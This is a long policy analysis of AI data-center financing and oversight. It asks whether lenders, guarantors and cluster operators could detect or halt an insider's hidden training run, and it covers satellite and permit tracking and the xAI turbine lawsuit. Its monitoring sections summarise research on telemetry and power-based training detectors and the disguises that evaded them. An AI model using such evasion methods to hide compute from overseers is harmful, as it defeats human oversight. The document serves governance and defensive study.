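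Lenders may doubt that a young lab will still be paying in year eight, so a stronger company sometimes adds a backstop, a promise to cover payments or losses if the lab doesn't pay. The $34.5 billion of debt behind Anthropic's leased TPUs shows roughly what such a promise is worth. Epoch AI found that investors accepted 5.75 percent interest on a $24 billion portion with a backstop but wanted 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion without one. On $24 billion, the difference is $660 million a year. The backstop accounts for only part of that, because investors in the $24 billion portion also get their money back first.

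Few of the actual contracts are public. In general practice, the parties have rights like these:

| Party | What it normally receives | What it may normally do after a default |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Proof of insurance, the tenant's accounts, entry to the building after notice | End the lease, claim unpaid rent, find another tenant |
| Construction lender | Budgets, progress reports, an engineer's approval before each payment, the borrower's audited accounts | Take over the company that owns the building, or sell the building |
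| Chip-leasing company and its lenders | Delivery records, proof of insurance and maintenance, inspections of the equipment | Take back the chips, lease or sell them, claim the remaining rent |
| Guarantor | The tenant's accounts, notice of missed payments | Cover the loss or take over the lease, then claim the money from the tenant |

An inspector who checks racks against a delivery list learns whether they are present and working, but not what is running on them.

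### The Abilene loans

Crusoe secured $15 billion of debt and equity for Abilene, including two JPMorgan loans totaling $9.6 billion, according to DCD. Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, Crusoe's partners in the company that owns the buildings, manage the money. Oracle has agreed to rent the site for 15 years.

JPMorgan's repayment therefore depends mainly on Oracle's rent. OpenAI buys computing from Oracle and does not appear to be a party to the building lease. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would ordinarily still owe the rent and need another customer for its machines. JPMorgan has good reason to study Oracle's accounts and the condition of the buildings, but very little to study OpenAI's workloads.

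The loan terms are private. If the company that owns the Abilene buildings defaulted, JPMorgan could ordinarily take over the company or sell the buildings with Oracle still the tenant. Lenders commonly agree not to disturb a tenant that is paying, since the rent accounts for much of the building's value. So even a foreclosure would probably leave OpenAI's computing jobs running.

### Nvidia's backstop in Pike County

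In Pike County, OpenAI itself will be SB Energy's tenant, and it lacks the long credit history that lenders want from a tenant on a 20-year lease. On August 17, 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced credit support for the first 4.25 gigawatts. Nvidia capped its total payments at $105 billion, according to a filing quoted by Universal Asset Owners (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported in July that Nvidia was discussing support of about $250 billion for the whole campus.

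According to The State of AI, Nvidia may have to pay if OpenAI becomes insolvent and defaults on a lease, or if OpenAI fails to pay. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* (2026) explains that SB Energy must then try to rent out the space at the same price and, if that fails, try to sell it. Nvidia covers the remaining shortfall.

Nvidia also chooses the remedy. It can take over the lease, force a search for a new tenant, start a sale or let the lease end. It can delay the decision for up to a year while covering the project's costs. OpenAI has promised to repay anything Nvidia pays out, but that promise may be worth little if OpenAI becomes insolvent.

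In its quarterly report, Nvidia described the guarantees as limited to "defined portions of lease and power payments". The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* found that the guaranteed value includes power and transmission costs as well as construction. The Next Web's contrast between rent and buildings is therefore too sharp. The size of the cap fits this broader coverage, at about $25 billion per gigawatt of IT power, well above Cleanview's $9 billion to $11 billion for an ordinary powered shell.

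Each guarantee generally takes effect only when OpenAI's lease on a finished phase begins. Nvidia expects the first of nine phases in its fiscal year 2029, which starts early in 2028. Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays, and the guarantees end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. Nvidia would therefore lose its rights as guarantor once OpenAI was financially strong, regardless of how OpenAI's leaders were behaving.

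In return, the site will house only Nvidia's equipment, with limited exceptions. Nvidia estimated in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* that each generation of its systems there could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. That gives Nvidia a strong interest in keeping the campus full and OpenAI buying.

Nvidia wrote in the same post that "OpenAI will build and operate a world-class AI factory" at the campus, but in its press release it wrote that SB Energy would build and operate "the data center". Together these suggest that SB Energy will run the building and OpenAI the computers, though marketing language is weak evidence of how the contracts divide the work. If that reading is right, no outside cloud company will administer the cluster, and the main outsiders with contractual rights at the site would be the landlord, its lenders and Nvidia.

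### The company that leases chips to xAI

SpaceX no longer has a landlord at Colossus 1. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reports that xAI had rented the former Electrolux factory from Phoenix Investors since March 2024, and that SpaceX bought it for $185 million on May 23, 2026. SpaceX's prospectus did not make clear who owned the building.

But the investment firm Valor Equity Partners does lease chips to xAI, through a $5.4 billion fund it raised to buy Nvidia GB200s. The asset manager Apollo supplied $3.5 billion, and Nvidia also backed the fund. The lease is "triple net", which generally means that the tenant pays for insurance, taxes and maintenance on top of the rent. That leaves the owner with little to do at the site except protect its property.

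SpaceX accounts for the Valor deals as loans and keeps the chips on its own books. It owed about $9.0 billion under the deals at the end of March 2026. In April it added a five-year lease with payments of $6.6 billion.

The remedies in these leases are not public. The owner of leased equipment can ordinarily take it back if the tenant stops paying, but SpaceX has plenty of income to cover the rent. At the full rate Anthropic agreed to in May, one month of its payments to SpaceX would nearly cover a year of rent on the April lease.

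Valor is also unlikely to restrain Musk. Its founder, Antonio Gracias, has sat on SpaceX's board for more than 15 years, and Musk has enough votes to choose its directors. If Gracias heard that someone was misusing Grok, he would more likely hear it as a director than as an owner of chips.

Solaris operates and owns most of the joint venture that supplies turbines to Colossus 2, so it has a more immediate way to stop the machines. Measured AI expects the venture to provide up to about 900 megawatts. Stonebriar Commercial Finance is lending up to $550 million for the turbines at 9.85 percent interest. If SpaceX stopped paying, Solaris could presumably withdraw the turbines, and if the loan went unpaid, Stonebriar could probably claim them. But losing that much power would disrupt both Grok and Claude.

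### Anthropic's suppliers as its backers

Broadcom supplies Anthropic with TPU systems and backs $30 billion of the debt that AI XPV Platform raised to buy such systems. Broadcom put its maximum exposure at $29 billion in its quarterly report, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom could either take over as lessee or have the racks sold.

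If lenders were still owed $25 billion of the backstopped debt and the racks sold for $10 billion, Broadcom would owe about $15 billion, and investors in the part without a backstop would receive nothing from the sale. Nobody has published a resale value for used TPUs, so outsiders can't tell how large Broadcom's loss would be.

Google supports the rent on the buildings. If Fluidstack stops paying at Lake Mariner, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes toward the project's debt. In exchange, Google received rights to acquire shares in TeraWulf.

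This support takes effect if Fluidstack fails, so Google could become the main tenant even if Anthropic had paid every bill. Anthropic's right to stay would then depend on contracts that are not public. TeraWulf has also said it expects "an investment-grade credit" to support Anthropic's rent in Kentucky, without naming the company.

Broadcom's $42 billion of notes are a loan to Anthropic itself, which can use the money only to pay chip rent. Rijo reports that notes issued during a "Breach Period" carry 13 percent interest instead of 9 percent. Anthropic has put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Certain defaults could make much of the rent due at once while limiting Anthropic's ability to pay it with notes, which could ruin a lab already short of cash.

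Google and Amazon have promised Anthropic more funding if it meets milestones, which are based on revenue for Google and computing capacity for Amazon. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the contracts it filed. It presumably has to show that it has met them to collect the money, which would give both companies figures about its business. Forlini puts the potential financing at $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Rijo gives $30 billion for Google, so the two may be counting different installments.

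### Whether financial rights restrain insiders

If an engineer diverted a twentieth of a leased cluster for two months to train a secret model, the rent under a take-or-pay lease would stay the same, whereas a usage-based cloud bill might jump. An inspector would find every rack in place. A landlord that supplies the electricity could see the site's total draw, but if the cluster is normally busy, a secret run that displaces approved work may barely change it.

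Financiers could still act if they learned of the misuse some other way. Commercial leases generally require the tenant to obey the law, so a landlord with proof of a crime might be able to declare a default. The landlord would usually have to give the tenant notice and time to fix the problem first. Ending the lease to stop a few people would also shut down all the lab's other work at the site.

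The landlord would also lose its rent, and a landlord with one large tenant may not be able to afford that. TeraWulf's Kentucky lease alone is worth about $19 billion to it, and AI XPV Platform would have to find another user for more than a gigawatt of TPUs. Theseus, the planned landlord for several Anthropic sites, could become just as dependent on one tenant. In Pike County, OpenAI owns part of its landlord, SB Energy. OpenAI and SoftBank, an investor in OpenAI, already held stakes in SB Energy when Nvidia agreed to invest $1.5 billion.

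Nvidia argues that another qualified tenant could take over the Pike County capacity because so many companies use its chips. The canceled Abilene expansion supports this, since Crusoe quickly replaced OpenAI with Microsoft. But that project was about 0.9 gigawatts. OpenAI is leasing roughly nine times as much in Pike County, and very few companies could lease that much.

Some lenders may soon have less reason to watch data center tenants closely. Fortune (2026) reported that SEC staff concluded in July 2026 that certain data center debt falls outside the rules requiring sponsors of securitized loans to keep part of the risk. A sponsor that passes all the risk to other investors has less to lose if the tenant fails.

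Outside financing makes it harder to build capacity in secret. TeraWulf, Fluidstack, Google and a group of lenders all had to know about the Lake Mariner buildings before they opened. An insider would struggle to finance a hidden data center this way, and would find it easier to divert machines the lab already had.

Lenders also have a financial reason to ask for stronger controls. Broadcom has said that Anthropic's use of its chips is "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success", and a serious case of insider misuse could damage that success. A lender could require independent checks on who uses a cluster, much as lenders already require insurance. None of the published terms for these sites include this requirement. The defaults that KSL describes cover "performance" as well as payment. A performance default could conceivably include breaking a promise about how Anthropic uses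 the equipment, but KSL does not define the term.

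## What a cluster operator can observe and stop

A cluster operator has the best outside view of how a lab uses its compute because it can monitor the racks in a data center while they run, not just count them as a lender's inspector can. But the operator normally can't see what the computing is for.

### What the machines report

Heim and colleagues listed the data cloud companies collect and how easily a customer could falsify it, and much of the later research on this question builds on their work. Names, billing addresses and login locations identify the customer, but a determined customer can fake many of them. Billing records show which chips a customer has and for how many hours. The customer can hardly alter these records because the provider creates them. The operator can also measure power draw and the traffic between servers, and some operators record how busy each chip and its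 memory are. Heim and colleagues learned from six interviews with commercial providers that companies often already collect such measurements to improve their services.

Network traffic is especially informative. Servers that constantly exchange data are probably working on the same job, even if the operator can't tell what the job is. A model that serves the public receives requests and sends answers all day, while a large training run has little contact with the internet.

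A technician repairing the cause of a slowdown may also learn which machines were working together. Each step of a training run has to wait for the slowest chip, so one faulty chip can hold up thousands of others.

The operator normally doesn't see the model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training, or the prompts that people send it. Both pass through the operator's machines, but encryption, software barriers and the contract protect them. According to Heim and colleagues, cloud companies don't open customer data without permission unless they must to keep the cluster working or comply with the law.

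A job's purpose is even harder to discover, because the power and traffic readings would look alike whether the training run was for a future product or an executive's private tool.

### Three levels of access

In a managed cloud service, the provider's software assigns machines to jobs. The provider can see when a job starts, which chips it uses and how heavily it uses them.

Under a bare-metal rental, the customer gets whole machines and installs its own operating system. The operator can no longer monitor the server from inside, but it usually still runs the network. It can also use a small management computer in each server to check temperatures and faults and to switch the machine off.

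A company that supplies only power and cooling sees much less. It can measure the electricity going into a hall and the heat coming out.

| Information | Managed cloud service | Bare-metal rental | Power and cooling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Company and user accounts | Company, and some user accounts | The tenant |
| Chips and hours | For each job | For each machine | Racks installed |
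| Chip activity | Yes | Limited, unless the customer shares it | No |
| Traffic between servers | Yes | Yes, if the operator runs the network | No |
| Power draw | For each server | For each server | For each hall or row of racks |
| Faults | Hardware and much of the software | Mainly hardware | Power and cooling |
| Weights, prompts and purpose | Normally hidden | Normally hidden | Hidden |

The column a site belongs in can depend on its contract. For example, OpenAI has confirmed that Abilene runs on Oracle's cloud, but not whether it rents bare metal there. Anthropic distributes its jobs with its own software, as Forlini reported, so a cloud company that provides it with a block of machines may not see the list of jobs running on them.

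### Telling training from other work

Heim and colleagues proposed "workload classification", in which providers use these measurements to sort jobs into types. They expected a very large training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a nearly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic among them. A provider could ask customers to declare what they were running, automatically check the declarations against the measurements and follow up on any mismatch.

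Earlier classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into categories, had identified the type of AI model in a job with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that classifiers would be as accurate in a working data center, because researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each mistake led to a report to a regulator.

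The number of chips in use is the simplest clue, but it is a weak one at a site with a single customer. Scher and Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that such a customer can split a large job into smaller ones that look innocent.

More detailed readings detect training better. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took readings once a second of nine measurements that Nvidia GPUs routinely report, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected data from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models and used it to build a classifier that distinguishes training from other work. The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time and mistook other work for training about 3 percent of the time.

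Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds trying to evade the classifier. They mixed training with inference, slowed the chips down and imitated cryptocurrency mining. In the last round, the attacker had a copy of the classifier and could train only while the copy estimated the chance of training at below 30 percent. Such tactics evaded the existing classifier up to 94 percent of the time. After the researchers retrained it on similar attacks, it detected 43 to 87 percent of attacks that were not in its training data.

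Training spread over several GPUs was much harder to disguise, and the classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of it. This is encouraging for an operator looking for a large run, but the largest test machine had only eight GPUs.

The method depends on nobody falsifying the readings. An ordinary cloud customer doesn't control the provider's underlying software, but a lab that runs its own cluster could report false ones. Even a bare-metal customer controls the operating system that the readings normally pass through.

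An outside sensor avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

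The clearest sign of training was the moment in each step when the chip updates the model's weights. The hardest disguise to detect hid small updates among long stretches of inference. The classifier caught it 48 to 88 percent of the time, and at least 98 percent after Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule to detect the brief dip in power during an update. Their four disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so an insider who used one would need more chips or more time.

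At a site with hundreds of thousands of chips, clamping a probe to each one would be a huge job. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied whether a single meter on the building's supply would be enough to detect training. In a large training run, the chips compute together and then exchange results together, about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Their program tracks this rhythm as it drifts. In simulations, it caught at least 96 percent of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

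The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. When the researchers averaged readings over one second, detection fell to 32 percent.

The researchers' most effective disguise varied the amount of work in each training step. The program still caught 87 percent of those runs within a day, and in a small-scale test the disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to reach the same result. But all the power traces came from a model of a data center, because the researchers had no measurements from a real one. Batteries between the chips and the meter could also smooth out the rhythm in the power draw. Colossus 2 already has a bank of Tesla batteries, which might do this unintentionally.

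### When training is the normal work

All these researchers treated training as the activity to detect and inference as acceptable, but training is routine at a frontier lab. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that most of it went to research and development. Less than a third went to serving customers, by the company's estimate. Even a perfect training detector would raise alerts constantly at a site used that way.

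A different approach is to learn what approved work looks like and flag anything else. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried this on one H200, using recordings of inference and idle time. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically three seconds after they began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of approved work. At that rate, 20,000 chips monitored separately would produce about 54,000 false alarms a day, so an operator would have to look for alarms on many chips at once.

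At a lab that trains models, though, the recordings of approved work would have to include training, and Kimpson found that this can keep the monitor from detecting hidden training. In one test, adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold cut detection of one kind of hidden training to zero. The monitor raised no extra alarms on approved work, so its owner would have had no warning of the failure.

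Misuse also does not have to involve training. Someone who runs thousands of copies of an unreleased model on a private project is doing inference, which a training detector would not flag.

A list of the lab's approved jobs would help the operator more than a better classifier. If the list gave the machines, start time and expected length of each job, the operator could look for busy machines that were not on it. This is close to the declarations Heim and colleagues suggested. It would work against an engineer who had no say over the list, but an executive who controlled the list could add a secret job under a dull name.

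### Confidential computing and attestation

Confidential computing protects data from the people who administer the machine processing it. The Nvidia H100 and many recent server processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner can't ordinarily read.

A customer checks what software is running on such a machine before sending it secrets, a process called attestation. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key from the manufacturer. The customer verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. If they match, the customer sends the key that unlocks its data inside the protected area.

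A lab that worries about a supplier copying its models has good reason to want this protection, because it would make it much harder for a curious administrator to read weights or prompts. The operator would still know which machines were busy, how much power they drew and how much data moved between them.

Attestation can also prove facts about a job without revealing the rest of it. Heim and colleagues suggested that a lab could show that it had run a particular safety evaluation or had not trained on a particular dataset. They cautioned that nobody had fully tested these methods in working data centers, and that methods for proving facts about training were less developed than those for checking finished models.

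A signed statement covers only the machine that produces it, so a lab could provide perfect records for nine tenths of a cluster and leave out the rest. An outside operator that knows how many machines the cluster has could ask for a statement from each one. A regulator that relied on the lab's own count could not be sure it had every statement.

Signed measurements could also make GPU readings trustworthy when the lab runs its own machines. Rahman and Tajdari concluded that this would require protected sensors, a signature on every reading and a guarantee that nobody had replaced the monitoring software. Each signed reading would also need proof that it was recent, so that the lab could not resubmit old readings. Without these protections, self-reported readings from a lab-run cluster are weak evidence.

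### Ways to stop a job

A cluster operator can stop work by blocking a user's login, disconnecting particular machines from the network or switching them off. It can also slow a customer down, or withhold extra machines while it asks questions. Heim and colleagues considered cutting off a customer's account highly feasible because providers already do it. They thought a provider could not block one particular model unless it could see the customer's code or data.

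If an operator suspects a secret job and knows which machines are involved, it can disconnect those and leave the others running. Otherwise, it may have to suspend the whole account, which would stop the account's other jobs too.

None of this necessarily ends the project. Labs regularly save copies of a model during training so that they don't lose weeks of work if hardware fails. An insider who still had access to the latest copy could resume training on other machines. To prevent that, the operator would also need to freeze the storage or warn someone at the lab who could.

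The contract determines when the operator may do any of this. A suspension clause lets the operator interrupt service quickly for certain reasons, such as unpaid bills or a security threat. A termination clause lets a party end the agreement, often after a notice period, such as the 90 days that Cape Fear Advisors reported for SpaceX and Anthropic.

An acceptable-use policy lists what customers may not do and can provide grounds for suspending them. But it is awkward to apply to an insider, because the provider's customer is the lab, and an engineer with a valid login looks like any other authorized user. A provider with doubts about a job would naturally call its contact at the lab, which works when the contact is honest and independent of the person responsible for the job. If that person is the chief executive, the lab's official answer may be that the job is approved.

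When Microsoft cut off services to an Israeli military unit in 2025, a newspaper had already told it what to look for, but an operator investigating an insider might have only an unusual traffic pattern to go on.

### A hidden job on 50,000 H100-equivalents

Suppose that someone at a lab secretly starts a training run on 50,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has 276,000 H100-equivalents and 340 megawatts of IT power, so the job would take up

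50,000 ÷ 276,000 ≈ 18 percent of the site, or about 62 megawatts.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If the chips averaged a third of that speed, the job would perform

50,000 × 10^15 × 1/3 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10^24 operations a day.

The training job would reach 10^26 operations in about ten weeks. A US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report training runs of that size. The job could therefore finish before a 90-day notice period ended.

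The site's electricity use might not change at all, depending on what the chips were doing before. The model that Kimpson and colleagues used gives a rough idea. In it, each chip has a fixed overhead of 250 watts and draws up to another 850 watts when it works. From their settings, training averages about 90 percent of that 850 watts and inference about 50 percent. Applied to 62 megawatts of equipment, the figures are:

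| What the chips did before | Power before | Power during the hidden job | Change | Change as a share of the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved training | 57 MW | 57 MW | None | 0% |
| Inference | 38 MW | 57 MW | +19 MW | 6% |
| Nothing | 14 MW | 57 MW | +43 MW | 13% |

The inference row is the least certain, because Kimpson and colleagues assumed its power level and did not check it against a real data center. But the first row holds whatever the exact numbers are, because a secret job that replaces similar training leaves the total the same.

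An operator may notice peaks in power use more readily than changes in the average. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centers in which training left only about 3 percent of the power supply to spare, compared with about 21 percent for inference. Training chips tend to reach peak power at the same time. A building operator that had planned for inference might therefore investigate a switch to training simply to avoid overloading its equipment.

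The same amount of computing would stand out less at newer sites, which are larger and have more efficient chips. The Lake Mariner campus in New York, which probably houses the first Anthropic Direct facility, uses Google TPUs. The estimate below assumes that these TPUs do as much computing per megawatt as the chips at Abilene.

| | Ordinary cloud | Abilene | Colossus 2, used by xAI | Lake Mariner |
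|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power for the job | Depends on the chips | About 40 MW | About 43 MW | About 40 MW |
| Share of the site | Depends on the site | 5% of the finished campus | 4% to 5% | 11% of the planned campus |
| Outsider best placed to notice | Cloud provider | Oracle | None with access to the machines | Fluidstack, if it has administrative access |
| Who could stop only this job | Lab or cloud provider | OpenAI or Oracle | SpaceX | Anthropic, and Fluidstack if it has access |
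| Who could cut the power | Cloud provider or its landlord | Building operator | SpaceX or its power suppliers | Building operator |

In an ordinary cloud, the job would be most visible if the insider had to order extra machines. At the rates Anthropic pays SpaceX, this much computing would cost well over $100 million a month. Staff at both the lab and the cloud provider would have to approve such an order, and the provider would have to find the chips. If the lab had already reserved the machines, its bill would stay the same, and the provider would have to rely on its technical records to notice the job.

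At Abilene, the job would need about 20,000 of the newer Nvidia chips, or two fifths of one building. Oracle could probably tell from the network that the chips were working together, but it would have little reason to worry, because OpenAI trains its models there. Oracle would need a tip from inside OpenAI or a list of approved jobs to recognize this one as unauthorized. It could then disconnect the machines involved and leave the rest of the campus running, whereas cutting the building's power would also stop the work on its other 30,000 chips.

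At Colossus 2, only SpaceX's own employees would have comparable records of xAI's work, and they could stop the job in minutes. Solaris, which helps supply the power, might see demand rise by a few percent if the chips had been idle, but would see no change if they had already been training Grok.

Lake Mariner is the hardest case to judge because nobody has disclosed who has administrative access. Its first building for Fluidstack has only about 42 megawatts, so the job would fill nearly all of it. Anthropic employees who expected to use those machines would soon ask why they were unavailable. If Fluidstack administers the cluster, its staff could also see the change and disconnect the machines. If Anthropic runs the cluster itself, the outside companies could stop the job only by shutting down the building, and they would see nothing in their power readings to justify that.

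## What satellites, permits and company filings reveal

Outsiders can photograph a data center from above and read what its builders file with regulators, courts and investors. Epoch AI combines these sources to estimate each site's computing capacity, and it publishes its results and method. On December 3, 2026, it estimated that its coverage was 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The research firm SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images but sells its model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

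### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI learns of sites from company announcements, news reports, social media posts, other databases and its own earlier research. These sources sometimes give only a city or county. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched satellite images for freshly cleared land. They found large buildings that matched an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data center has rows of backup generators, a substation and a lot of cooling equipment outside.

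The cooling equipment is the best clue to a site's size, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. In images where each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less, Epoch AI can count the cooling units and the fans on each one. It compares the fans and the size of each unit with the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat the unit can remove. It then calculates

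IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. To estimate total facility power, Epoch AI multiplies the result by 1.2 at a hyperscaler's site and by 1.4 elsewhere, unless it has better information.

Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, provided a good test of the model. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model estimated their capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

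Most checks have been less exact. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's predictions ranged from 77 to 118 percent of it. The group expects about four in five of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. The group once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts for one building, far too much for its size. The model can't measure Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside, though each can hold tens of thousands of chips.

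To estimate the number of chips in a building from its power, Epoch AI needs to know which chips are inside. If nobody has disclosed that, it looks at which chips the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. It divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including a share of the power used by the servers and network. It then multiplies the number of chips by each chip's speed on 8-bit numbers and divides by the speed of one H100 to get H100-equivalents.

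### Colossus 2 from above

xAI's second Memphis data center shows how well this works. In an image from September 8, 2025, Epoch AI counted 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts, or 1.65 megawatts each. SpaceX later disclosed in its prospectus that the first cluster there had about 110,000 GB200 processors and used about 210 megawatts, which is 1.91 kilowatts per processor. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for other computer equipment, making 2.18 kilowatts. The chillers could therefore support

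200 megawatts ÷ 2.18 kilowatts ≈ 92,000 chips.

By Epoch AI's figures, each of these chips is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the image implies roughly 232,000 H100-equivalents. Dividing and multiplying by the factor of 1.4 gives a range of 166,000 to 325,000. SpaceX's own chip count is equivalent to 278,000 H100s, so an estimate from the chillers alone would have been about 17 percent too low. Without the prospectus, an analyst would also have had to infer the type of chip, which adds error that this range doesn't include.

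The image was available more than eight months before the prospectus, but by June 2026 Epoch AI was relying mainly on SpaceX's numbers. Its figure of 946 megawatts adds the usual 14 percent to SpaceX's total of 830 megawatts for the processors and their servers. Estimates based on the cooling equipment and the turbines were about 850 and 900 megawatts, respectively. SpaceX had described the last 400 megawatts as its next phase of expansion, and the images made Epoch AI confident that SpaceX had completed that phase.

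Forecasts are less reliable. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach about 1.5 gigawatts in early 2027, but the cooling it can see or predict from building plans would support only about 1.39 gigawatts. SpaceX would need mobile coolers to make up the difference.

### Permits, utility records and thermal images

Most data centers need an air quality permit because their diesel backup generators pollute. The permit lists the number and size of the generators, whose total capacity often matches the site's peak power, though the largest AI sites increasingly have less backup. Applications can also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the facility's owner. Tax records can help too. Epoch AI used a tax abatement agreement in its research on Crusoe's Goodnight data center.

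Permits describe what a company may build, which can differ from what it has built. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* notes that xAI originally had permission for 15 gas turbines at its first Memphis site, but aerial photographs showed 35 there at the peak. xAI generates power for Colossus 2 in Southaven, Mississippi. The state approved 41 permanent turbines there in March 2026, with a capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts, but xAI had installed none of them two months later.

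Utility documents can reveal a company's plans before it starts building. In May 2025 the Memphis utility was supplying 150 megawatts to Colossus 1, and xAI had asked for another 150. For Colossus 2, the utility was studying options from 260 megawatts to 1.1 gigawatts. Regulators sometimes publish contracts or their main terms, as Georgia's did for OpenAI's Project Camellia. But a contract sets the most a site may draw, and customers and utilities generally don't publish the meter readings that would show actual use.

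Thermal cameras can show whether a machine is running. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to work out when a data center has begun operating. The environmental law group Earthjustice has published thermal drone footage of turbines running at Southaven.

### The Southaven turbines

On July 25, 2025, xAI told Mississippi's environmental regulator that it planned to install temporary gas turbines at Southaven. Four days later the regulator replied that the turbines needed no permit, because each would sit on a trailer and stay for less than a year. According to the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI had 18 turbines in place by the end of August and 27 by December.

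The NAACP, a civil rights organization with members living nearby, disagreed with the regulator. In its *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), sent on February 13, it warned xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech of a lawsuit over the turbines, and it sued on April 14. The complaint covered 27 turbines, but aerial photographs had shown six more by then, bringing the plaintiffs' count to 33.

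On May 6 the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would stop the turbines while the case continued. Later that month the regulator put the number of turbines at 46. Emails that the plaintiffs' lawyers had obtained between the regulator and a consulting firm indicated that xAI had added 19 turbines since late March, according to Gizmodo's *xAI Got Sued Over Its Gas Turbines*. Gizmodo reported that Cleanview then counted 59 turbines in satellite images from mid-May, while WIRED counted 57.

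| Date | Turbines | Basis for the count |
|---|---|---|
| End of August 2025 | 18 | Plaintiffs' brief, from site records |
| December 2025 | 27 | Consultant's update, cited by the plaintiffs |
| April 14, 2026 | 33 | Aerial photographs, cited by the plaintiffs |
| Early May 2026 | 46 | State regulator |
| Mid-May 2026 | 59 | Satellite images, counted by Cleanview |

The dates suggest that xAI kept adding turbines, although Cleanview treats the regulator's 46 as a correction of the plaintiffs' 33. The last two counts may also cover slightly different equipment, since the regulator counted "temporary-mobile" units and Cleanview included some that looked semi-permanent. If the April and May photographs are comparable, xAI added 26 turbines in about a month.

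On June 15 the Justice Department sided with xAI, asking to join the case and end it, citing national security. The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out that a rule the US Environmental Protection Agency had issued five months earlier seemed to contradict the government's position. The court postponed the injunction hearing planned for August 24. xAI agreed with the state regulator to remove all its temporary turbines by July 2027, according to Webull.

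Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19 that the government could join the lawsuit but could not end it on its own authority (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that the Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department did have that power.

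In the latest ruling, on October 30, Brown denied xAI's request to dismiss the lawsuit. According to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026), she found that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its view that the turbines were exempt, but that the court did not have to follow that view. In her view, the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules. The ruling did not decide whether xAI broke the law (*xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, Bot Mutiny, 2026). In late November, Earthjustice, which represents the plaintiffs, still listed no decision on the injunction on its case page, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*.

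The turbines were easy to detect, since xAI had told the regulator about them before installing them and outsiders could count the house-sized machines from the air. But almost 15 months passed between the start of construction and the October 30 ruling, and xAI more than tripled the number of turbines in that time. The delay came from disputes, first over whether the turbines needed a permit and then over who could enforce the law.

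The possible fines may not be much of a deterrent. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 59 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $7.3 million a day. Anthropic's original contracts with SpaceX were worth about $41 million a day at the full rate, although they also covered Colossus 1.

An insider's secret training run would be much harder to catch in time. It could finish in ten weeks without any new turbines, so outsiders would have no photographs to use as evidence in court.

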